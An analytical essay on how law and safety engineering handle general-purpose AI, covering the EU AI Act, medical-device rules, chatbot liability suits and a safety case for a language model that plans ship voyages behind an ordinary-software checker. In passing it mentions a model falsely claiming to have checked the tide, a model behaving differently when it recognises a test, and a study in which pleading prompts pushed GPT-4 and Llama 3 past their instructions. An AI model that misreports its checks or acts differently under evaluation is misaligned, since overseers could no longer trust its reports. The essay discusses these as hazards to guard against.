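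The government's case rests partly on reliability. In *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, a commentary sympathetic to the Pentagon, Eastman (2026) describes this as a refusal to depend on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer adds that the majority accepted Anthropic's ability to influence its models as a security risk. The same ability let Anthropic repair Fable's safeguards in July. Customers who want a developer to be able to correct a model after release have to accept that it could also change the model in ways they don't want.

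The government can also appeal to democracy, because voters can remove a president who fights a war badly but not the head of an AI company. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee takes a similar view of AI risks in general. It holds that decisions about which risks society should accept must ultimately rest with a government accountable to Parliament. But the committee is asking for stricter limits on developers, whereas the Pentagon wanted a developer to drop limits it had set itself.

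There is a case for letting the developer limit how customers use its system. Anthropic, for example, has tested Claude more than any customer has, and may have good reason to think it too unreliable to choose targets without a person. Companies also commonly decline work they object to, and an army can buy from another supplier. Allowing "all lawful purposes" sets a weak limit where the law is out of date. Legislators wrote much of surveillance law when reading millions of private messages would have taken an enormous staff. A language model can do that reading without the staff, even if the law stays the same.

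These arguments support Anthropic's right to refuse a use better than they support a right to remain a supplier. The Pentagon could reasonably have ended the contract and found another model. A designation that also applies to contractors is harder to justify unless Claude would endanger their work too, and the majority and the dissenting judge disagreed about whether it would.

With the June suspension, the same government had, within a few months, found Anthropic's limits too loose for the public and too strict for the military. A government could hold both views consistently, since it trusts its own forces more than it trusts strangers. But a developer's policy is a poor way to settle either question, because it binds only that developer's customers. If Congress prohibited fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance with AI, the law would cover every model the Pentagon could use, including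 open-weight models that no developer monitors.

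## How does the law treat a product with no single intended purpose?

A law can bind every developer, unlike a usage policy, which binds only one developer's customers. But most product safety laws also start from the maker's stated purpose. Regulators cannot examine every product closely, so they use the stated purpose to decide which ones to focus on and what evidence to ask for. It also helps divide responsibility between the maker and a customer who uses the product for something else.

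In 2012 the Court of Justice of the European Union applied this principle to a machine that recorded the brain's electrical activity. Its maker, BioSemi, had not certified it as a medical device, and a competitor, Brain Products, asked a German court to stop its sale. The Court of Justice held that equipment for studying a bodily process is a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. Two identical machines could therefore fall under different laws. This causes much more trouble for a language model, whose developer could describe it truthfully without mentioning most of its uses, than for a brain recorder, which laboratories and clinics buy for fairly predictable reasons.

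### Two sets of rules in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has separate rules for AI systems and for general-purpose AI models, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Most duties fall on the "provider", the organisation that develops a system or model, or has someone develop it, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A provider may be a model's developer or a company that builds a product on someone else's model.

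The Act's treatment of AI systems depends almost entirely on their intended purpose. It defines this as the use the provider intends, including the "specific context and conditions", according to the provider's instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) distinguish intended purpose from reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is use outside that purpose that may result from human behaviour or interaction with other systems that the provider could reasonably foresee.

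Under the Act, a system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an assessment by an outside body. It is also high-risk if its intended purpose is listed in Annex III, which covers uses in eight areas, including education, employment and policing. Foreseeable misuse does not by itself make a system high-risk, but the provider of a high-risk system has to consider it when managing risks.

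The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different systems. A general-purpose AI system uses such a model and can itself serve a variety of purposes. ChatGPT is a general-purpose system built on a general-purpose model.

The Act's duties for model providers don't depend on a model's intended purpose. Providers must document how they trained and tested the model, give information to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of openly released models are exempt from some of these duties. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test for and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic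 operations is in this category.

Engineers usually estimate the number of operations in training as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. For the main pretraining stage of the larger Olmo 3 model, this gives

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (5.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁴,

or about a tenth of the threshold. Olmo 3 can draft a discharge summary or rank job applicants, but the Act does not presume that it poses a systemic risk.

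In July 2026 the EU amended the Act with the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). It postponed the rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The main dates are now:

| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Duties for providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Enforcement of those duties by the Commission's AI Office | 2 August 2026 |
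| Ban on systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, or of children | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. A chatbot may lose this exemption quickly if its provider replaces the underlying model every few months.

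### A chatbot that ranks job applicants

Suppose a company receives 400 applications for one job, and a recruiter gives the CVs to a general-purpose chatbot and asks it to rank the best 20. Recruitment is listed in Annex III, and the European Commission treats tools that score or rank candidates as high-risk. This holds even when recruiters can override the ranking, because the system's purpose remains the same.

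The Act exempts some minor tasks in the listed areas. The company could use AI to schedule interviews or organise CVs in a searchable database without having to follow the high-risk rules. But the exemption never covers profiling, which includes judging people automatically from their personal data. An applicant could also use the same chatbot to improve a CV for this job, and the Commission's draft places that use outside the high-risk category. Both uses involve the same model and the same CV, but only the recruiter's use can exclude somebody from an interview.

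Who has to comply depends largely on how the chatbot's provider has described it. If the provider has clearly excluded recruitment everywhere it describes the chatbot, the chatbot is not high-risk when the company gets it. Under Article 25 of the Act, anyone who then changes the intended purpose of such a system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of a provider. The law blog Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) interprets this as covering an organisation that uses an off-the-shelf tool to sift CVs, even if it has developed nothing.

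The company would then need a risk management system, technical documentation, logs, human oversight, evidence of accuracy, an assessment that the system conforms to the Act, and an entry in an EU database. The company could do some of this, for instance by swapping the names on identical CVs to check whether the ranking changes. But the Act also sets quality criteria for training data, and the company has never seen the text the model learned from.

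If the provider instead presents the chatbot as suitable for almost anything, its intended purpose under the draft guidelines includes high-risk uses, particularly if they are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding recruitment in the terms of service would not help a provider that advertises the chatbot for recruitment. DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) describes this as potentially a high bar, because many providers market their chatbots for human resources.

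| | Provider clearly excludes recruitment | Provider markets the chatbot for anything |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the provider's duties | The company | The chatbot's provider |
| The company's other duties | Those of a deployer | Those of a deployer, such as competent oversight and telling applicants about the AI |
| Help from the chatbot's provider | None under the main cooperation duty | Instructions for a high-risk system |
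| Who supervises the provider | A national authority | The AI Office, if the same firm made the model |

The chatbot's provider therefore has a strong reason to exclude recruitment, and the amendments make it stronger. The European Union now requires an original provider to give a new one technical documentation, information about the system's known limitations and ways it fails, and access for testing. The fine for failing to do so can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. But the original provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The company would then take on the duties of a high-risk system's provider without being entitled to this help. A separate rule requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its parts, including AI models, but a supplier that has forbidden the use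 is unlikely to sign one.

The law is therefore more likely to discourage this use than to make it safe. That may be good if the company buys a tool made for recruitment instead, but it is less helpful if recruiters keep using the chatbot without telling anyone, as staff at West Midlands Police did with Copilot.

The meaning of Article 25 is also unsettled. DLA Piper writes that the user of a multi-purpose system, not its provider, defines the intended purpose. That may be the effect of Article 25, but it conflicts with the Act's definition, which refers to the provider's intention. It is unclear whether someone "modifies" a system's purpose just by typing a request. If so, one employee could make an employer the provider of a high-risk system in a few seconds. Otherwise, the company could rank all 400 applicants with an excluded chatbot and escape the rules. The Commission is preparing separate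 guidelines on Article 25, but only the Court of Justice can settle the point. Until December 2027, an applicant has to rely on older laws on discrimination and data protection.

### Medical device or not

Medical device law also depends on the maker's purpose. *Policing the Boundary Between Responsible and Irresponsible Placing on the Market* (Freyer, Wiest and Gilbert, 2025) explains that software is a medical device in the EU if its manufacturer intends it for purposes such as diagnosis, monitoring or treatment, and that American law is similar. In *Large Language Models and software as a medical device* (2023), the British regulator, the MHRA, says that a language model is unlikely to be a device if its developer directs it only at general purposes and makes no medical claims, but probably is one if somebody develops, adapts or directs it towards medical purposes.

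Freyer and colleagues describe two products that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2024. Ordinary ChatGPT was not a medical device. Health Tracker: BP Monitor, a phone app with an estimated five million downloads, offered users an "AI Doctor" and a choice of cartoon specialists, and it suggested diagnoses and treatments. Freyer and colleagues think these claims made the app a medical device, although no regulator had approved it and it opened with a disclaimer.

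They tried three cases on the app, and two doctors judged all the advice inadequate. In one case, a user who had just taken a long flight reported chest pain and shortness of breath, which can mean a blood clot in the lung. The AI Doctor suggested jet lag and recommended rest and light exercise. Three conversations are too few to establish an error rate, but a maker seeking approval would have had to look for this hazard. Ordinary ChatGPT might have given the same answer in 2024, and its developer would have had no duty to look for the hazard.

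In the United States, how software is regulated depends on its user as well as its purpose. Congress exempted some software that supports health professionals, as long as they can review the basis for a recommendation and don't have to rely mainly on the software. The hospital's dosing assistant might qualify because it shows the nurse the formula and the numbers, but software that calculated doses for patients at home would not.

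Makers who accept that their product is a device may still lack development records, and the MHRA says that this does not exempt them. Updates are another problem. The FDA lets makers of AI devices get changes within set bounds approved in advance, according to *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence*. But a maker that builds on another company's model can hardly describe that model's next version in advance.

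### Telling a model to stay within the rules

A maker might try to keep a model outside the device rules by instructing it not to act like a device. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter tested this approach on GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 3 in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (2025). Their 2024 preprint, *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices*, describes the method and results.

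The researchers began each conversation by telling the model that it was a decision support tool in a doctor's office and that the FDA had not authorised it as a device. It could only support health professionals' decisions, not replace or direct their judgement. The researchers also warned it that giving a specific diagnosis or treatment instruction would break the rules, especially in an emergency.

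Each model then received three requests. The first was for advice on preventive care. The second described an emergency: a cardiac arrest, sepsis, a severe allergic reaction, a stroke or an opioid overdose. In the third, the user begged for help, claiming to be "just an intern" who had no idea how to proceed. The researchers ran each of the five scenarios five times, so each model gave 25 responses to each request.

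| Request | GPT-4 responses that broke the rules | Llama 3 responses that broke the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | 100% | 52% |
| Plea from the intern | 80% | 36% |

Llama 3's final responses about preventive care contained no device-like advice, but in four cases it first produced such advice and then replaced it with a refusal. A user could have read the advice before it disappeared.

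In the experiment, a written instruction did not reliably confine these models to a legal category. This is weaker evidence about what a careful maker could achieve, because the researchers typed the rules into ordinary chats. A company building a product can put the rules in a separate set of instructions that models are trained to prioritize, and can check the answers with a second program. Both models also date from May 2024, and newer ones generally follow instructions better.

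Breaking the rules also sometimes produced good advice. For the overdose, GPT-4 recommended calling an ambulance, starting resuscitation and giving naloxone, which reverses the effects of opioids. A model that followed the researchers' instructions would have withheld this advice from a frightened intern. Weissman and colleagues considered all the recommendations clinically appropriate, but this is hard to reconcile with their examples, in which Llama 3 recommends aspirin for the stroke, the allergic reaction and the overdose. Aspirin can make a stroke worse if the cause is bleeding. A model could also give bad advice without breaking the rules, so the legal test did not measure whether advice was medically sound.

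Weissman and colleagues suggest that the FDA may need a way to authorise "generalized" decision support that is not tied to one indication. They admit that nobody knows how best to assess the safety of a device with such a broad use.

### From a finished model to a medical purpose

Baxter decided what its pump was for before designing it. A company that wants to make a medical device from a language model starts with something that can already do many medical tasks, and has to decide which of them to claim. Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine*, argue that EU device law assumes a company chooses the purpose before designing the product, and fits badly when the company chooses it afterwards.

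In the usual order, which they call "forward-walking", the maker states the intended use, estimates and reduces its risks, and then monitors the device after sale. Their example is a tool that lets family doctors upload a patient's notes and chest X-ray and ask questions about them. The maker intends it to help them decide whether to refer patients aged 40 to 85 with common symptoms for suspected lung cancer, and not for use in emergencies.

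The maker has assessed the tool only for finding cancer, but the tool will also answer a doctor who asks it to rule out a lung abscess, an infection that can look similar. Attempts to reduce risk can also reveal new hazards. While improving the tool with human feedback, the maker may discover that it invents symptoms that aren't in the patient's notes and bases a wrong diagnosis on them. Some of these invented symptoms will become apparent only after many doctors have used the tool.

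Onitiu and colleagues would therefore have the maker first examine who might use the model and what they might ask, what each round of further training improves and worsens, and which errors will persist at scale. The maker would settle on an intended use only after this, choosing one it can defend. For the lung tool, the maker might find that free-form questions cause most of the problems. It could then replace the text box with a single button that checks an X-ray for signs of cancer, and claim only that use.

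This realistically describes how companies develop such products, and it makes them look for unplanned uses early. But Onitiu and colleagues go too far in saying that a doctor's question can introduce a new intended use. Under EU device law, the manufacturer sets the intended purpose, and a doctor who asks about an abscess is using the device outside that purpose. Manufacturers already have to consider such misuse if they can reasonably foresee it. When users can type anything into a text box, almost any medical question is foreseeable, so the rule may be adequate in principle but require more analysis than any manufacturer can do.

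A maker that works backward could also test a model on fifty tasks and claim the three with the best scores, some of which will be high by chance. To guard against this, it would have to test the model on those three tasks again with new patients.

### ChatGPT Health and the FDA

OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT Health is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment" matters legally because it is a claim about intended use. OpenAI promises that the service will explain test results and help people prepare for appointments, so it is harder to call general-purpose than ordinary ChatGPT. At launch, the company did not offer the service in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

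Two students, Quincy Martin and Alex Peile, argue in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* that the disclaimer is not enough. The FDA judges a maker's intention objectively, from evidence that can include the product's design, its distribution, and the maker's knowledge of how customers use it. OpenAI knows that people ask ChatGPT about their symptoms. Martin and Peile conclude that if OpenAI sells a health service without effective barriers to diagnosis, diagnosis is part of the intended use.

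Their argument from design is stronger than their argument from knowledge. OpenAI chose to combine a person's records with individual answers, which brings ChatGPT Health closer to what a doctor does. Knowledge is weaker evidence because Google knows that people search for their symptoms, yet few would call its search engine a medical device. In 2021 the FDA clarified that it would not infer a new intended use for an already authorised device solely from the maker's knowledge that clinicians use it that way. This rule does not protect ChatGPT Health, which has no authorisation, but it is a reason for some caution about relying on knowledge alone.

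In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its guidance on decision support software for professionals. It no longer intends to enforce the device rules against software that gives a clinician a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Some answers that Weissman and colleagues counted as violations might therefore be acceptable now, but emergencies remain difficult because clinicians have little time to check the reasoning.

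The revision did not extend the exemption to patients. Software that diagnoses them can still be a device, but Martin and Peile report that the FDA leaves health chatbots unregulated in practice. Oddly, a hospital that builds a careful tool and states its medical purpose may need authorisation, while a company that serves millions of patients and denies any such purpose does not. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that ChatGPT Health underestimated some emergencies, but no rule had required OpenAI to run a comparable test before launch.

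### Purpose, ability or actual use

These laws use three triggers for regulation. Purpose is the oldest, and it gives regulators something definite to test, such as whether a tool finds lung cancer in patients of a certain age. But the maker writes the statement of purpose and can avoid expensive duties by writing it narrowly. The Commission's draft guidelines limit this by requiring all of a provider's marketing to be considered together. They have little effect when a provider never mentions medicine but its customers ask medical questions anyway.

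A regulator that classifies models by ability can act before anyone has chosen a use, as the AI Act does for models with systemic risk. This makes sense for help with biological weapons, where more ability means more danger, but many ordinary harms become less likely as ability increases. The AI Doctor mistook a possible blood clot for jet lag because it was not good enough at medicine, and a better model would probably have been safer. A threshold based on training computation would impose the most duties on the model least likely to make this mistake.

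Regulating actual use would cover the recruiter and the nurse whatever the developer had written about intended use, without burdening the many people who use the same model for harmless things. But unless somebody monitors private conversations, regulators usually learn about a use only after something has gone wrong. The duties would also fall on people who know little about the model. A small company ranking applicants cannot find out what was in the training data, and a patient asking about chest pain should not have any legal duties to meet.

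The EU's new ban on sexual images combines three triggers: purpose, foreseeable outcome and actual use. It prohibits a provider from marketing a system whose purpose is to make such images of real people without their consent, or of children. It also covers a system with a different purpose if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system to make the images. The provider of a general image generator therefore can't rely on its stated purpose to avoid the ban, but it can comply by building adequate safeguards.

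Legislators could extend this approach to other harms that are recognisable from the output, such as working instructions for a nerve agent. It would be much harder to apply to wrong pump rates, because every general-purpose model will foreseeably give some, and no filter can identify them without knowing the patient, the drug and the concentration in the syringe.

### Liability for foreseeable use

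In injury cases, courts have long looked beyond a product's intended purpose. In *Evans v. General Motors* (1966), an American appeals court held that a carmaker did not have to design for collisions, because they are not part of a car's intended purpose, even if the maker can foresee them. Two years later, in *Larsen v. General Motors*, another appeals court rejected this reasoning. It held that collisions are a common result of ordinary driving, so General Motors had to take reasonable care to make them less deadly. The *Larsen* view prevailed, and the court that decided *Evans* abandoned its rule in 1977.

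By the same reasoning, a chatbot's developer could be liable for a use that its policy forbids. In the first major test, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued after her 14-year-old son became attached to a chatbot and killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the case to proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas in the conversations. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

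*Raine v. OpenAI* concerns a general-purpose chatbot. The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, sued OpenAI in California in August 2025. They say he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork and later discussed methods of suicide with it. In its reply that November, OpenAI denied responsibility, listed "unintended" and "unforeseeable" use among its defences, and pointed to terms that forbid using ChatGPT for self-harm.

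Arguing that a use was unintended is a separate defence from arguing that it was unforeseeable, and the second is harder to sustain. OpenAI certainly did not intend the use, but it had already listed emotional reliance among the risks of GPT-4o. Its estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning came after Adam Raine's death, so it is weak evidence of what OpenAI could foresee at the time, though it would be strong evidence in a case about a later death.

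Counting uses can thus increase a developer's legal exposure, which might tempt some developers to count less. Doing so would give them only limited protection, because courts generally also consider what a reasonable maker would have found out.

Besides foreseeability, the injured person in many American states must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the harm. If a chatbot's wrong answer about a pump rate injured a baby, the parents could propose that the chatbot refuse all dosing questions, but refusing them all would also block a great many correct answers. They might do better to argue that it should have asked for the concentration on the syringe. The hospital and the nurse would probably be easier to sue, because both owe the baby a duty of care whatever software they use.

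Deployers have already been held liable for what their chatbots say. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger after the chatbot on its website gave the passenger wrong information about discounted fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

Suppliers can face claims too, as *Mobley v. Workday* shows. Derek Mobley claims that Workday's screening software discriminated against him when he applied for jobs with its customers. In 2024 a federal judge in California allowed claims to proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly let it make part of the decision to reject applicants. In 2025 the judge let the age discrimination claim proceed on behalf of other applicants over 40. Workday sells its software for recruitment,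 whereas the provider of a general-purpose chatbot could argue that no employer had given it a role in rejecting applicants, especially if its terms excluded use in hiring.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and requires courts to consider a product's reasonably foreseeable use when deciding whether it is defective. A court can presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the injured person shows that it is likely. This could help a patient who received a wrong dose because of a language model's error, since nobody can trace such an error to a faulty line of code. The directive would not help a rejected job applicant, because it covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not discrimination.

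## How can a general-purpose model be assured inside a safety-critical system?

Liability law mostly applies after someone has been hurt, but engineers who want to put a language model into a ship or a hospital need to show beforehand, traditionally in a safety case, that it is safe enough. A safety case needs a stated use, which a general-purpose model lacks. But the people who build a system around the model can state what that system is for and argue that it is safe enough for that use.

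The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in response to the 1957 fire at the Windscale reactor, starting in 1965. Offshore oil, the railways and most recently high-rise housing followed, each after a disaster, according to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025). The regulator sets the goal, and the company has to show how it meets that goal, because it knows its own plant best. Safety cases can turn into paperwork, as a review found after the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006. Critics also point out that there is little robust evidence that safety cases improve safety, and Habli and colleagues accept that industries adopted them mainly because they seemed sensible.

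### A language model that plans voyages

McDermid and colleagues mention a language model that proposes voyage plans for an autonomous vessel. *LLM-VLM Fusion Framework for Autonomous Maritime Port Inspection* (2026) describes several projects that already use language models to turn written instructions into plans for uncrewed vessels, and notes that older, rule-based planners have trouble balancing safety, time and energy. In *World-Model-Grounded LLM Planning for AUV and ASV Navigation Near Offshore Wind Farms*, Buchholz and Carlucho (2026) use a separate model of the vessel's physics to determine how long a command should run and whether the vessel will drift into an obstacle, because they say language models can't do either.

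Suppose a company operates a small uncrewed cargo ship between two ports on the same coast, and staff in a control centre on shore can take over at any time. *Risk-Informed Path Planning* (2026) distinguishes between planning a whole voyage, choosing a path over the next few minutes, and correcting for wind and waves many times a second. The company first decides to use a language model only for planning the voyage. The model reads the shipping order, the weather forecast and official warnings to ships, then proposes a list of waypoints with a speed for each leg. Conventional software steers the ship and avoids other vessels. Because the model plans only the voyage, there is time to check each plan before the ship follows it.

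The company then writes an operational design domain. It covers the two ports and the water between them, waves of up to 2 metres, a draught (the depth of the hull below the waterline) of up to 4.5 metres, charts updated within the past week, and a working link to shore. The language model could also plan an Atlantic crossing or do work unrelated to shipping, but the ship's software accepts only waypoints within this stretch of water.

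Engineers can look for hazards by applying the guidewords of a HAZOP study to the plan. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024) that AI may need new guidewords, such as "is a lie".

| Guideword | What could go wrong | Safety requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The plan ignores a warning about a new wreck | Every leg stays a set distance from every hazard in current warnings |
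| Too much | The ship goes too fast in shallow water | At least 1 metre of water stays under the hull |
| Other than | The model reads a depth in feet as metres | Depths come from the official chart, never from the model |
| Late | A new plan arrives after the ship has passed the turn | The ship follows the last approved plan until a new one passes |
| Is a lie | The model claims to have checked the tide but has not | No check relies on the model's own explanation |

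The requirements must be specific enough to test. Habli and colleagues give the example of a satellite that detects wildfires. It must find 95% of the active fires it photographs, locate each to within 200 metres, and report it within three hours of its start. It must also raise no more false alarms than the existing service, which averages 52 a month.

### Checking the plans with ordinary software

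A conventional program can check the second requirement with a short formula:

water under the hull = charted depth + height of tide − draught − squat.

Squat is the extra depth to which a ship sinks when it moves. For a hull of this kind in open water, a common rule of thumb puts it at 0.7 × speed² ÷ 100, in metres and knots. Suppose the model proposes 12 knots over a bank where the charted depth is 5.2 metres and the tide adds 1.1. The ship would squat by 1.0 metre, leaving

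5.2 + 1.1 − 4.5 − 1.0 = 0.8 metres,

so the checker rejects the plan and sends back the reason. The model tries again with 8 knots. Squat falls to 0.45 metres, 1.35 metres of water remain, and the plan passes.

Bloomfield and Rushby describe the same loop for schedules, computer programs and other designs. If a design passes the checks of a tool that engineers have built and assured in the traditional way, it doesn't matter how the AI produced it. They add that the tool may be unable to analyse a very original design. For instance, an aerodynamic simulator might be unable to model an aircraft with different left and right sides.

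The number of repeated attempts also needs a limit. If the checker wrongly passes one bad plan in 1,000 and the model submits 20 bad plans in a row, the chance that at least one gets through is about 2%. After three rejections, the company could have the ship follow a stored route or wait in port.

How much the checker reduces the risk depends mostly on which dangers it can recognise. Suppose that one proposed plan in 100 is dangerous and the checker misses one dangerous plan in 10,000. Only one voyage in a million would then start with a dangerous plan. But suppose that a tenth of the dangerous plans involve something the checker has no data on, such as a naval firing exercise announced in an ordinary written notice. The rate is then

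0.01 × (0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 1) ≈ 0.001,

or one voyage in 1,000. Making the checker ten times more reliable at what it already checks would barely change this figure.

This is a problem for the company, because written notices are a large part of why it uses a language model. Conventional programs could already find the shortest safe route across a chart, so the model is most useful where its work is hardest to check automatically. Someone on the shore staff could take perhaps a minute to compare each notice with the area the model marked on the map. Better still, authorities could publish the warnings as data that the checker can read directly.

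### Layers of protection

Bloomfield and Rushby contrast two ways of making such a system safe. Engineers who take the trustworthiness perspective try to make the AI itself reliable through training, fine-tuning and testing. Those who take the dependability perspective rely on the AI as little as possible and surround it with simpler parts that they can understand. Bloomfield and Rushby favour the second, although they regard the two as ends of a spectrum.

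Their main reason is the amount of testing the first would take. If all anyone knows about a system is that it has run for n hours without failing, it has about an even chance of running for another n hours without failing. On that basis, it would take about 115,000 years of testing to demonstrate the aviation target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Engineers meet such targets by examining the design as well as testing the system. If that examination makes them 95% confident that the system has no faults, they can expect about 10n more hours without failure after the first n. So 10,000 hours of failure-free testing could support the 100,000 safe hours that a small fleet might need in its first year, and the experience of that year would then support the next.

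The company can use this reasoning for the checker, a small program that engineers can examine line by line, but not yet for the language model. Putting the checker between the model and the steering lets the company base much of its safety argument on the checker.

The ship can have further layers of protection. Its steering software can stop the ship if the echo sounder measures less water than the chart shows, and the shore staff can take over. These layers help only if they do not all fail for the same reason. The planner and the checker use the same chart, so an error in it could cause both to fail, but the echo sounder measures the actual depth.

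Guards are harder to build when they have to recognise things around the ship. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) explores using models that interpret images to detect hazards at sea and choose safety manoeuvres. A program can calculate the depth of water under the hull, but to check whether a shape ahead is a kayak, it would need its own image-recognition system, probably another learned model. Buchholz and Carlucho obtained 96% accuracy with a model that used satellite pictures, charts and forecasts to work out where a surface vessel could go. This is impressive for a research system, but a 4% error rate is much too high for the last layer of protection.

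Bloomfield and Rushby also consider language models "simply unconnected with the way the world works". They underrate current models, which solve many problems that require a good grasp of physical facts, but the case for external guards does not depend on this claim. Even if the model planned better than any human navigator, the company would still need evidence of how rarely it fails.

### From evidence to claim

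The safety case's top claim might be that the planning function is acceptably safe for voyages between the two ports under the stated conditions. The company can divide this into smaller claims:

| Claim | Main evidence | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| The hazard analysis covers the important hazards | Workshops with navigators, simulator trials | Company |
| No plan reaches the steering without passing the checker | Review and tests of the connections | Company |
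| The checker rejects plans that break the requirements | Analysis of its code, tests | Company |
| Dangerous plans that the checker cannot recognise are rare | Navigators' review of a sample of plans | Company, for the version it tested |
| The model in service is the one the company tested | Records of every change | Developer |
| The test routes were new to the model | Training data | Developer |
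| The model does not behave differently when it recognises a test | Experiments on the model's internal workings | Developer |
| The ship stays safe when no plan passes | Sea trials of the stored routes | Company |

A reviewer should be able to see why each piece of evidence supports its claim. For the fourth claim, the company would have to explain how it chose the sample and why the coming year's voyages will resemble it.

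Three of the claims depend on facts that only the developer has. The second matters because a model trained on published accounts of a route may plan that route well but do worse on a new one. A contract could oblige the developer to disclose these facts, but a shipping company with one small vessel has little bargaining power. The company can rely less on the developer by writing new test routes itself and by mixing tests with real requests, so that the model is less likely to distinguish them.

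The developer's own safety case may not fill these gaps. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) find that safety cases for the most advanced models concentrate on whether a finished model is safe to release, whereas those in aviation cover decisions from the start of design to the end of service. An aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful choices throughout its development, and crash-free tests are only part of the evidence. Feakins and colleagues also criticise a published template that uses test results as direct support for the claim that a model poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, but gives no reason why the results support that claim.

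The company also has to decide what counts as acceptably safe. Lee and colleagues observe that safety cases for AI often rely on comparison, for instance by arguing that a system is no worse than what it replaces. Guidelines from DNV, which sets technical standards for ships, aim for autonomous vessels to be at least about as safe as crewed ones. Removing the crew could add accidents as well as prevent them. Human actions contributed to 54.2% of the marine accidents and incidents that European authorities investigated between 2015 and 2024, a figure that *Risk-Informed Path Planning* cites and that people sometimes use to support autonomy. But crews also notice and correct bad plans, and accident reports do not include those occasions.

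### The BIG argument

Habli and colleagues propose a general structure for such cases, which they call the Balanced, Integrated and Grounded (BIG) argument. It weighs safety against other values such as privacy and fairness (balanced), connects the technical claims with social and ethical ones (integrated), and builds on established safety engineering (grounded). It has four linked parts.

The ethical argument is at the top and covers who benefits and who bears the risk. The cargo ship benefits the company and its customers, but people in fishing boats and kayaks share the risk. Habli and colleagues would require the company to show that no group bears risk without benefit, or to change the plan until that is true.

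The system argument covers the ship, its surroundings and the people who work with it. It has separate branches for operation inside and outside the stated conditions, so the company must also explain what happens when the waves reach 3 metres. The description of those conditions should reflect how people really work. In intensive care, for example, nurses sometimes have to start an infusion before a doctor has written the prescription, and an AI assistant that required the prescription first could delay an emergency drug.

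The third part applies to models that engineers train for a specific purpose. One such model recommended doses of a drug that raises blood pressure in patients with sepsis. The engineers found that it recommended sudden, large dose changes in 35% of the cases they examined, compared with 3% for clinicians. They added a penalty for such changes to the training objective, gave the model information about the previous dose, and retrained it, which reduced the figure to 8%. They could trace a danger to the patient to a specific term in the training objective. A shipping company that rents a closed model can't do this, because it doesn't control the training.

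The fourth part is for general-purpose models, and a case for a specific use can link to it. It covers whether the model has dangerous abilities, such as helping with weapons, and whether controls limit them. This is useful for society, but the company learns little from it about how often the model misreads a firing notice. The BIG argument shows where evidence about the model's ordinary mistakes would fit, but gives little help in getting it. Habli and colleagues call for case studies of real systems.

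*What's Your Context* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2025) extends the BIG argument to companies that build closed general-purpose models into safety-critical systems. It discusses both upstream and downstream work, and concludes that the way developers make these models can be too complex for established, context-specific methods to handle. The shipping company faces this problem, since it can describe its own use in great detail and still lack three of the facts in the table.

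### When the supplier changes the model

The company's evidence covers one version of the language model, but suppliers update their models. Lee and colleagues point out that traditional safety cases assume an approved system stays the same. A new version may plan better on average but misread tide tables that the old one read correctly. If the model changes after a safe first year, the company also can't use that year to argue that the second will be safe.

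An update affects some claims more than others. The checker will reject a plan that leaves too little water under the hull, whichever version wrote it. But the claim that dangerous plans the checker cannot detect are rare is based entirely on results from the old version. Adding protective layers also makes updates less disruptive, because less of the safety argument depends on the model.

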